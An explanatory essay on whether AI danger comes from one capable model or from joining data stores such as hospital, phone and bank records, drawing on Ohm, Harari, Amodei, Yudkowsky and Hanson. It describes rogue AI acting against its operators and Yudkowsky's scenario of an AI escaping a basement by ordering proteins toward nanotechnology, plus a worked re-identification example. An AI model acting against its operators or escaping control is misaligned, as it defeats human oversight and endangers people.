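# Does the Risk from AI Lie in a Single System or in Joining Many Data Sources?

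## The dispute and the terms it needs

AI companies train their models on very large amounts of text, images and records. They also increasingly connect the finished models to data that other organisations hold, such as medical files and bank transactions. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether the danger lies in a single system or in joining many data sources.

Some think that no AI system is very dangerous alone, and that the danger would come from joining separate stores of data and the models behind them, because each store holds something the others lack. Others think the danger lies in a single capable model, which might do great harm with public knowledge alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that many limited AI systems working together could reach a general ability that none of them has alone, and that safety researchers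 have given this possibility far too little attention. Others expect competition to keep data and models apart, since companies guard whatever gives them an advantage.

The point about competition is a forecast. It should reassure people who fear the joining of data, but it does little for anyone who thinks a single model could be dangerous by itself. Competition may also cause harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts it among the sources of catastrophe because it can push companies and states to deploy unsafe systems in a hurry.

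### A hospital, a phone company, a bank and a model

In a hypothetical city, a hospital keeps patient records, a phone company logs where its customers' phones have been, and a bank records payments. An AI company there runs a general-purpose model, meaning one that can handle many kinds of task, from writing code to explaining a blood test.

Two of the three possible links to the model already exist as products. OpenAI released a bank-account connection for ChatGPT on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*. It covers more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. In July OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records. Connecting these records could help many people. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions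 to ChatGPT, and the relevant information is often scattered across patient portals, medical records, apps and wearable devices.

Neither service draws on a phone company's location log, so that link is hypothetical for now. Both are also meant for users' own accounts. Joining everything about one consenting person differs from joining the records of a whole city, but people arguing about "joined data" often switch between the two.

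### Models, systems and the data around them

Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the phrase "an AI". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them blurred the boundary between model and system. They propose defining a model narrowly, as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and everything else attached to them, such as standing instructions, filters, databases, tools and permissions. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, usually with some memory and a means of planning.

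A data store is a body of data that one organisation holds under its own rules of access. A hospital's records are one store, and a bank's payment records are another. Sun and colleagues assign a store to the model or to the system according to when its data is used. They place training data within the scope of the model, because it shaped the parameters, and assign data that the system looks up while it runs to the system.

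A back-end model powers a product out of the user's sight. AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app, ran on another company's language model. When a Shanghai court tried the app's two developers in 2025 over its sexually explicit output, they argued that the ability to produce it came from the model they had integrated. The court instead considered the instructions, safety settings and design they had put around the model, and convicted them. The same back-end model can evidently be harmless in one product and harmful in another.

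Clearview AI, a US face-recognition company, made a similar argument about data. By 2024 it had gathered more than 50 billion facial images and converted them into lists of numbers that its software compares with an uploaded photograph. As Sun and colleagues recount, the company described its algorithm as a neutral back-end model, separate from the database. A US settlement in effect accepted this separation by restricting access to the database while leaving Clearview free to sell the algorithm without it. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the lists of numbers themselves as biometric data about identifiable people. Both positions have some merit, since the algorithm can't identify anyone without faces to compare against, and no human could search 50 billion pictures by eye.

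### Four ways of joining

The city's organisations could use their data together for one task in several ways, which differ in what they transfer, who controls it afterwards and whether anyone can take it back.

In pooled training, the hospital, the phone company and the bank hand over copies of their records, and a developer trains one model on all of them. The records then exist twice outside their home, once in the training set and once as an influence on the parameters. The developer controls both. Deleting the training set is easy, but removing the influence is hard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out what removal would have to mean. Let D be all the training data and F the part to forget, say the hospital's records. The developer has removed F if

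Dist(Unlearn(model trained on D, F), model trained on D without F) ≤ τ

Here Dist measures how far apart the two models' probability distributions are (we compare distributions because training involves chance), and τ is the tolerance. Exact removal requires the two distributions to be identical.

The sure way to make a model forget F is to retrain it from scratch without F, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes as computationally infeasible in most cases. Many methods that need less computation only train the model not to output the material. Yoon and colleagues point to studies in which a paraphrase, a question in another language or a little further training recovered the supposedly forgotten material. Skills can also remain after the facts are gone. For example, a model that no longer recites a set of worked mathematics problems may still reason better for having trained on them.

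A variant called federated learning keeps the records where they are and sends only parameter updates to a central model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has seen limited use for language models because synchronizing the participants adds heavy overhead and performance suffers.

Connection at use does not change the model's parameters. The model queries the stores, and the system adds the results to the input for that one answer. Data can still be copied in the process. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* says that when a patient signs in to the hospital's portal and consents, a copy of the records goes to OpenAI. The hospital keeps the original, which ChatGPT cannot edit. If the patient disconnects the account, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* gives the same period for bank data held by OpenAI and Plaid. Anything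 that has already entered a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. More generally, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests on a model cannot establish that information has gone from the stores, memories, tools and other agents around it.

A company can also change where it draws the line between connection at use and pooled training. At the July launch, OpenAI excluded both the connected records and every conversation that used them from training, whatever the user's settings. According to the help page, OpenAI still excludes the records, but conversations that refer to them now follow the user's general training setting. A blood result that a patient discusses with ChatGPT may therefore reach a training set unless the patient has turned that setting off.

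Routing tasks among several models combines their work without moving the underlying data stores. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trend. The coordinator then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. In the city, a coordinator might ask the hospital's agent whether a certain person attended on Monday, and the bank's agent what that person paid for on the way home. The agents exchange only questions and answers, and each data holder can refuse. But only the coordinator sees the combined answers, and the hospital may never learn how its answer was used. If the hospital withdraws its agent, that prevents future answers but does not recall earlier ones.

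Lastly, the organisations could train models separately and then combine them. Shi and colleagues built FlexOlmo, a family of language models, in this way. Every data owner starts from the same public model and trains one additional module, called an expert, on its own data. The public part stays frozen during this training, so experts still fit the same base even if their owners never coordinate. A router then scores how well each expert suits a given piece of text and selects the ones that will process it. Only a set of parameters leaves the hospital. The hospital controls how its expert is trained, but whoever assembles the final model decides how that model is used.

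This kind of joining can be undone unusually cleanly, because removing an expert also removes its data's influence. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on unrelated tasks, though anyone who had kept a copy of the expert would still have it. While an expert is in place, its parameters can leak a little of its training data. To measure this, the researchers took 10,000 documents from their mathematics data, gave each model the opening of each document, and counted how often it reproduced the continuation almost word for word in ten attempts. The combined model did so for 0.7% of the documents and the mathematics expert alone for 1.6%, against 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. They think these rates are probably an upper bound for their data sets. The combined model's rate is tolerable for web pages about algebra,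 but at that rate a hospital with 100,000 patient files would expose 700 of them to an attacker who already had the opening lines. For private data, the researchers recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the result.

### When joined data is worth more than its parts

Joining creates a new danger only if the joined data can do something that the separate stores could not. Complementarity is the name for this case. Write V(A) for what store A is worth for some purpose. Then A and B are complementary if

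V(A and B together) > V(A) + V(B)

Suppose the hospital releases a table for research with the names removed:

| Patient code | Arrival | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 March, 09:10 | Chemotherapy |
| 17 | 20 March, 14:40 | Chemotherapy |
| 22 | 3 March, 09:10 | Physiotherapy |

The phone company's log shows whose phone reached the hospital, and when:

| Subscriber | Phone arrives at hospital |
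|---|---|
| R. Okafor | 3 March, 09:05 |
| R. Okafor | 20 March, 14:35 |
| L. Brandt | 3 March, 09:05 |

Neither the hospital's table nor the phone log is enough to find R. Okafor's treatment, because the table contains no names and the log contains no treatments. Someone with both can find it in a few seconds. Only patient 17 came on both days, and only Okafor's phone was there on both days, so Okafor is patient 17 and the table gives the treatment. If one answered question counts as 1, the two sources together have a value of 1, which is more than the sum of their separate values, 0 + 0.

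The value of joining data stores depends on the purpose and on how much the stores overlap. Someone who wants to know how many chemotherapy sessions took place in March needs only the hospital's table, and the phone log adds nothing. Two logs of the same phones would mostly repeat each other, so together they would be worth less than the sum of their separate values. Anyone who claims that joining is dangerous therefore has to specify which stores are joined and for what use.

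Models can show something similar. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, Shi and colleagues' public model scored 68.7, the best of seven models further trained on one closed data set each scored 64.7, and the combined model scored 70.8. They interpret this as synergy between the modules, and it may well be. But the combined model beat the public model by only about two points, and it kept the public module whole, while the single-set models had lost some of the public model's knowledge. Comparing the combined model with the public module plus just one expert would test complementarity better.

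### Three kinds of harm

The word "dangerous" covers at least three things here, and the right answer to the dispute may differ for each.

Technical capability for attack means abilities such as designing a weapon or breaking into computers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents without needing anyone's medical history.

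Another risk is power over people through knowledge of them: finding them, predicting what they will do, blackmailing them, or picking out those who might object. Hendrycks and colleagues class mass surveillance as malicious use, alongside bioterrorism. That makes sense if the concern is bad intentions, but the two require quite different things. A security service that wants the names of everyone who visited a particular clinic can get nearly everything it needs from phone logs, whereas a poisoner gains little from data such as bank payments.

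The remaining kind is AI that acts against its operators, which Hendrycks and colleagues call rogue AI. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) likewise list warfare, power and control as separate categories, among 13 drawn from 86 papers. They record what the literature contains without judging its plausibility. They adopt the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which places the danger in the model by tying it to the "high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". However, a recital to the same Act lists access to tools among the factors that influence the risk.

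If an AI acts against its operators, what its access lets it do may matter more than what the records reveal. ChatGPT's finance connection can read balances and transactions but cannot move money, pay bills or make trades. If the model using this connection went wrong, it could mislead the account holder or disclose what it had seen, but it could not empty the account unless someone also gave it permission to make payments or it found another way to move money.

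## The case that the danger comes from joining data

People who see joined data as the danger mostly worry about power over people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, applies the argument to dictatorships. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies it to governments that buy records about their own citizens, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The law professor Paul Ohm (2010), in *Broken Promises of Privacy*, worked out an earlier version, in which the villains were blackmailers and unscrupulous advertisers and AI played no part. None of them sets out the whole argument, but their reasoning fits together like this:

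1. Separate data stores are complementary.
2. A model can exploit the joined stores cheaply.
3. Someone with the means and a motive will join them.
4. Systems that use only separate stores lack the resulting power.

Therefore the danger comes from joining.

It may look as if complementarity already implies that separate systems lack the power, but it doesn't. Suppose the harm becomes serious once the value of the data to an abuser reaches some level T. The argument then requires

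V(A) < T, V(B) < T and V(A and B together) ≥ T

Two stores worth 5 each and 20 together are complementary. If T is 15, the danger comes from joining them. If T is 4, each store is already dangerous alone, and joining them increases the danger.

### How harmless records add up

Ohm gives the most careful account of complementarity. He describes an "accretion problem" in databases that organisations release after removing people's names. Anyone who links two of these databases learns something new about the people in them, which helps to identify people in a third, and so on.

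In Ohm's example, researchers had matched two users of IMDb, a film website, to supposedly anonymous ratings released by Netflix. Some people online said they didn't care who knew what they had rented. Ohm replied that the match could be the middle of a longer chain, which is hypothetical but made up of fairly ordinary steps. A similar list of films on Facebook might supply the person's real name. Because many people reuse a username, the IMDb name might also lead to an account on a support site for victims of child abuse. A blackmailer would then have a name and a secret, even though nobody had leaked anything more sensitive than film ratings.

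Ohm measures progress along such a chain by entropy, the amount of uncertainty left. He compares it to Twenty Questions, where each answer rules out some of the possibilities. If N people are equally likely to be the one in a record, the entropy is log₂ N bits, and a clue that halves the number of candidates supplies one bit. In a city of 1,048,576 people, identifying someone takes 20 bits. A phone log that narrows the candidates to 1,024 supplies 10 bits. If bank payments supply another 10 and the two clues are independent, only one person is left.

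The bits add up, 10 and 10 making 20, but the harm does not add up the same way. The phone log alone leaves the blackmailer with 1,024 candidates and no one to threaten, while both sources together give him a name. This is why Ohm wants regulators to care about leaks of dull facts. He pictures each person at one end of a hallway and their most damaging secret at the other, with a series of locked doors in between. He argues that privacy law mostly restrains whoever holds the key to the first door (data that identifies people) or the last (data that is sensitive in itself), and tends to ignore those with keys to the middle doors.

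Ohm thinks that for almost everyone in the developed world, some computer holds at least one fact that an enemy could use for blackmail, discrimination, harassment or theft. He calls the worldwide collection of these facts the "database of ruin". In 2010 he stressed that it existed only in potential, and that nobody has to build it because the ability to link existing databases is enough. He assumes, without a count, that almost everyone has such a fact on file, and he grants that some people have much more to hide than others. His article also set off a long dispute over whether removing names protects anyone. Narayanan and Felten argue in *No silver bullet* (2014) that there is no evidence that it works.

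Harari's best-known comparison is less helpful on this point because it changes two things at once. He writes that a single database with all the information about a billion people would produce much better algorithms than one with partial information about a million. Increasing the number of people adds more data of the same kind, which might help a great deal even if different data stores are not complementary. Only the change from partial to full information about each person is relevant to whether they are complementary, because it adds new kinds of data.

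Two of his other examples are better. A government that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records could look for genetic variants linked to particular diseases, which it couldn't do with only one of the two. He also imagines North Koreans having to wear bracelets that monitor blood pressure and brain activity. A jump in blood pressure means little by itself, as does looking at a picture of Kim Jong Un, but if both happen at the same moment, the regime has reason to suspect the wearer.

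Amodei writes that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. He lists movements, web browsing and associations, but does not show how much more these reveal together than any one of them does alone.

### Why AI would make joined data usable

Harari and Amodei are much more useful than Ohm on what changes when large amounts of data become easy to analyse. Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. In the twentieth century, this concentration was a handicap because nobody at the centre could process everything fast enough to decide well. Harari gives this as one reason why the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. AI can process enormous amounts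 of information centrally, and machine learning improves with more of it, so concentrating information may become a decisive advantage.

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds that autocracies have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI tools need very few operators, which also makes it easier for a democratic government to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its security services on its own population. His example is a government that records every public conversation in the country, which he thinks the US Constitution would probably allow. Until recently no one could have sorted through the recordings, but an AI could transcribe and compare them to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

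Harari and Amodei have different kinds of joining in mind. In 2018, Harari expected a central database to produce better algorithms, which is pooled training. Amodei describes an existing model that reads records someone has bought or made, which is connection at use. Evidence that models improve with more training data would therefore support Harari's mechanism but have no bearing on Amodei's, which could work even if training on the records added nothing.

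Either mechanism can be oppressive even when it is inaccurate. Harari recounts how, in October 2017, a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "Good morning". Facebook's translation software rendered it as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him before they discovered the mistake. Better cross-checking against other data might have prevented the arrest, but more monitoring would also produce more false alarms like this one.

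Ohm does not argue for this step. Skilled researchers did the linking he describes, and he thought it could take months, years or decades before most people were in real danger.

### Who would join the stores

Ohm originally relied on an adversary who links databases from outside. In 2012 he turned to businesses themselves in *Harvard Business Review*, in a passage that the privacy blogger Dissent reposted under the title *Don’t Build a Database of Ruin* (2012). He wrote that businesses were in an arms race to turn customers' secrets into money and were combining their data stores to win it. He doubted that anyone could take the resulting database apart. According to IAPP's *Big data collection must slow down* (2012), he proposed that businesses slow down until institutions found better solutions. Ohm expected competition to lead businesses to combine their data, while the opposite forecast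 expects it to make rivals guard their data from each other.

Amodei points to governments. Under current US law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that agencies including the Defense Department have bought browsing and location data from brokers, who repackage what advertising markets and other commercial trackers collect. Senator Ron Wyden lists the tax authority, the FBI and the border agency among the other buyers. Sauvik Das, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the reporters that the industry gathers as much as it can about as many people as it can, because any of it might be useful later. Once data from many trackers is for sale, a buyer with enough money can do much of the work of joining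 it.

An agency that buys several data sets has not necessarily linked them person by person, and neither Amodei's statement nor the Bloomberg report shows an agency doing so for a whole population. Harari offers the least argument for this step. He describes what an authoritarian government would gain by ordering its citizens to hand over their data, but leaves the reader to infer that some government will do so. He also concedes that new technologies could have the opposite effect, and mentions blockchain, a method of keeping shared records without a central authority, as a possible but unproven counterweight.

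The argument requires less joining of data than Ohm's phrase "database-in-the-sky" suggests. A government that wants to control its own citizens needs only their records, not the whole world's. Amodei similarly argues that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population.

### What separate systems can do already

The claim that separate systems lack the power that joining them creates has the weakest support. Harari argues that central databases would beat partial ones, which doesn't show that partial ones are harmless. Amodei's statement doesn't address the question, and his essay gives a reason to doubt the claim. He writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world and use that access to read all electronic communications. If so, an already capable model could join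 separate databases itself, and keeping them apart would protect people only as long as each one's security held.

Ohm comes closest to defending the claim. He says the ruinous fact about each person has until now been scattered in pieces across dozens of databases, disconnected from the person's identity. That is true of the hospital's research table, which has no names in it, but not of the hospital's own patient files, which show what R. Okafor was treated for. A thief who copied those files would not need the phone log. Some single databases without medical data also reveal a lot. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, told Bang and Gallagher that location data can be used to infer health problems and political beliefs, and can show that someone is talking to a lawyer or a reporter.

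The claim that the danger comes from joining data is strongest for an outsider who has only nameless or fragmentary records, and for a government that wants a full profile of everyone rather than a list of people who visited one address. Those cases matter, but they don't support the broader view that no system is dangerous until someone joins it to others.

### Data on people and technical knowledge

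The same argument could apply to technical knowledge. If several laboratories each held unpublished results that were not enough on their own to build a weapon, a model with access to all of the results could fill the gaps. The four premises are the same, but the evidence for them in the original argument does not apply here.

Okafor's treatment is a particular fact that no model, however intelligent, can deduce from general principles. The model has to find it in a record or infer it from traces that Okafor left. How a pathogen spreads, by contrast, is a general fact, so someone without one laboratory's results may find them in the published literature, repeat the experiment or reason towards the answer. This makes it much harder to show that separate systems lack the power, because a system without access to a store of technical results may still get the knowledge another way.

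Harari's article describes an extreme case of learning without anyone's records. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero program taught itself chess in four hours by playing against itself, with no human games to study. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a champion program that could draw on centuries of human experience, and won 28 and drew 72. Chess is unusually suited to this because a program can generate as many games as it needs and use the rules to determine who won. Biology has no equivalent, and joining laboratory records may well be worthwhile, but showing this would require evidence from laboratories, which a study of phone logs doesn't provide.

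Amodei's account of biological weapons puts the danger in one model and does not depend on joining closed data stores. He notes that genomes are freely available and that attackers usually lack practical know-how. He fears a model that can guide a person of average ability through the process over weeks or months, helping with whatever goes wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

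A defender of the joining argument could correctly reply that any such model has already combined a vast number of sources in training. But if training on public text counts as joining data stores, every general-purpose model does it, and the claim that the danger comes from joining data no longer conflicts with the claim that it comes from a single capable model.

Harari's DNA database doesn't fit neatly into either version, because it uses data on people to produce general knowledge of genetics. Amodei worries that advances in biology may eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry. Neither writer argues that a joined genetic database would speed up those advances, but if it did, the example would support both versions.

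### Is cheap analysis the real change?

Governments and companies held huge quantities of personal data long before language models, so the new element may be easier analysis, with joining data only incidental. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, argues that AI strengthens the surveillance system the US built after the attacks of 11 September 2001 even if no one gathers or connects any more data. He says the government used to collect more than it could interpret, and AI helps it make sense of what it collects. He borrows a distinction from Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out what they think and intend.

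AI analysis can even make joining data unnecessary. In 2018, as Yank-Jacobs recounts, researchers reported that an AI could predict a person's age, gender, smoking status and risk of heart trouble from an image of the retina. A snoop who would once have needed both the eye clinic's image and the person's medical history may now need only the image.

The reply is that joining data and cheap analysis multiply each other's effect, because joining adds detail to each person's file and cheap analysis lets a state afford more files. Suppose an analyst needs 40 hours to piece together one person's life from joined records. A city of a million people would take 40 million hours, or about 20,000 analysts working for a year. A state might do this for a few hundred suspects, but hardly for everyone. If a model could do the same work for a dollar a person, the whole city would cost a million dollars.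 If that model had only the phone log, though, the million files would show where people went, but most of what they contained about purchases, reading and illnesses would be guesses.

This seems right for Amodei's case, and it explains why he mentions scattered data and massive scale in the same sentence. But it weakens any claim that joining alone is the danger, since the same joined records would have threatened far fewer people in 1990.

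The retina example is also a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the model could learn to detect smoking only after someone joined images of eyes with information about whether their owners smoked. Only the study patients' data had to be joined. The trained model can then draw the same inference about people who shared nothing but a picture of their eye, and keeping those people's other records separate does little to stop it.

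## The case that one capable model is enough

A capable enough model may not need to be given other people's data, because it can look up, work out or steal what it lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute to build self-improving AI safely, defended an early and extreme version of this view in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) and in a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Both times he was arguing against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who doubted that any one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world.

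### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky expected a small team to combine a few deep insights of its own with published research and build an AI that could rewrite its own program. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario. Each rewrite would make the AI better at programming, and so better at the next rewrite. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described this loop, now called an intelligence explosion.

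At Jane Street, Yudkowsky also sketched how the AI gets out of the basement. It copies a great deal of human knowledge off the internet. It works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and receives them in 72 hours, which gives it a start on building advanced nanotechnology. The AI does this without records from any hospital or bank, but it still depends on an enormous public collection of text and on a laboratory that accepts orders from strangers.

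The 2008 piece puts a related loop into mathematics. Suppose computer speed grows as eᵗ, where one unit of t is the time that speed takes to multiply by e (about 2.7). Now suppose the researchers who design the chips are themselves programs running on those chips, so that faster chips make them think faster. If y is the total thinking time they have had, starting from 0, then

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(1 − t)

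y grows without limit as t approaches 1, which takes about 26 months if chips double in speed every 18 months. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen literally, and he pointed out that if returns are poor enough, the loop runs slower than ordinary progress.

Hanson thought this kind of model left out too much. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. He also doubted that a few insights could make an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

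Hanson's own view, which he began to set out in *Shared AI Wins* (2008), is that a mind's power comes mostly from "content", the huge number of particular things it knows and can do, and only a little from its architecture. At Jane Street he compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few New Yorkers would move there, because a city's value comes mainly from all the people in it doing specific things. AI developers who follow common standards can use each other's improvements, so a developer working alone has to beat everyone else's combined work. He added that Edinburgh had a head start in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed trading partners and other places could copy it.

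Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, only smaller, and they know things about catching ants that humans don't, yet humans outperform them in every branch of science. He took this to mean that a modest change in architecture had let one species outcompete all the others. Hanson replied that the important change was probably the ability to pass on culture, and that other species had no way to copy it, whereas rival AI projects can copy each other.

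That seems a good answer to whether one project would win, but it is less good as reassurance. Yudkowsky observed that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that they won't, as a group, race ahead of humans. Hanson responded that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate people without wrecking those institutions.

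### What later AI bore out

Hanson was badly wrong in 2008 when he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He had more hope for projects like Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky's guess that an AI could absorb human knowledge straight off the internet looks much better. Today's language models learn mainly from raw text, with an architecture that takes a few pages to describe, and none of the leading ones needs Cyc.

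But all that text is content in Hanson's sense. He wrote that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do. He was also right that designs would converge. Nearly all leading models are versions of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement one laboratory publishes usually works for its rivals. Yudkowsky expected AIs to find it hard to trade what they learned, because two AIs that learned about apples separately would in effect think in different languages. Models can share learned skills, as FlexOlmo's experts do, but those experts fit together only because they all start from the same public model.

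The basement part of the scenario has held up worst. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as clever as a human's. He meant running a mind, not training one, and people do now run small models on laptops. But a desktop that did 100 billion operations a second would need about three million years to perform 10²⁵ of them, an amount that large developers now exceed in training.

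Something like his loop has started, but inside large companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. That pace is still far from a takeover within weeks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

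One fair test of Hanson's point about copying is how long a leader stays ahead. The research group Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. According to its *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 had the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. So one company can hold a dangerous ability alone for about half a year. At the present pace, that is far too short for Yudkowsky's scenario but long enough to do damage.

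### Rules that look at the model

The EU AI Act comes close to writing the single-model view into law. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A common approximation shows what goes into that number, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

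A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens falls just under the threshold. Another trillion tokens would put it over, whether they came from one website or a thousand hospitals, because the rule measures the amount of data regardless of how many sources it came from.

The legislators could have set a computing threshold without rejecting the joining argument. According to Caputo (2025), computing power is an appealing measure because training on this scale takes scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see who is doing it, and because the amount used roughly predicted how capable the model would be. The Act also treats the threshold only as a presumption. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering, among other things, the quality of its training data, the tools it can use and how many businesses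 rely on it.

The prediction has become less reliable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

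The laboratories' safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without strong safeguards. One is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test this, a developer might ask novices to attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

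A framework of this kind can catch a dangerous model no matter how its developer built it. But it would miss a mediocre model that a government had connected to every phone log and bank account in the country, because the model itself would pass.

### Progress without more text

If capability comes mainly from adding data sources, the single-model view becomes partly the same as the joining view. Recent evidence from the developers suggests that better algorithms have also mattered a great deal. According to IT之家, McCandlish credits them, and not just more computing power, with much of the recent gain in capability, although he still considers computing power an important foundation for research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, a measure from the first stage of training, has drawbacks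 as the basis for a limit on new models. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on such limits.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

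IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. The same pattern is smaller in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

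The timing fits too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the original index began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so pretraining still matters. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

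Data may still have been important to these gains. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, which a developer may have to collect or buy. Researchers also often label any gain that computing power doesn't explain "algorithmic", and that can include gains from better-chosen training text. Only experiments that vary the data and hold everything else fixed can separate these causes. But programming problems are very different data from patients' files, and these gains don't seem to have required access to closed stores of personal records.

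AlphaZero, the chess program in Harari's article, made all its own training data, and its sister program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in the same way. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence for his view because it played better without using centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Later work gave Hanson some support. AlphaStar, which the same company built to play the video game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating human players, even though StarCraft is far simpler than running a business or a war.

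Mathematics and programming, like chess, suit learning through practice because a computer can check the results, but practice will not reveal R. Okafor's treatment.

Hacking is much closer to chess, because an attacker can run an exploit (input or code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) and see at once whether it works. The software under attack is often public, too. If a single model can develop any dangerous ability without new outside data, hacking is a likely one.

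### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model. On its own, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

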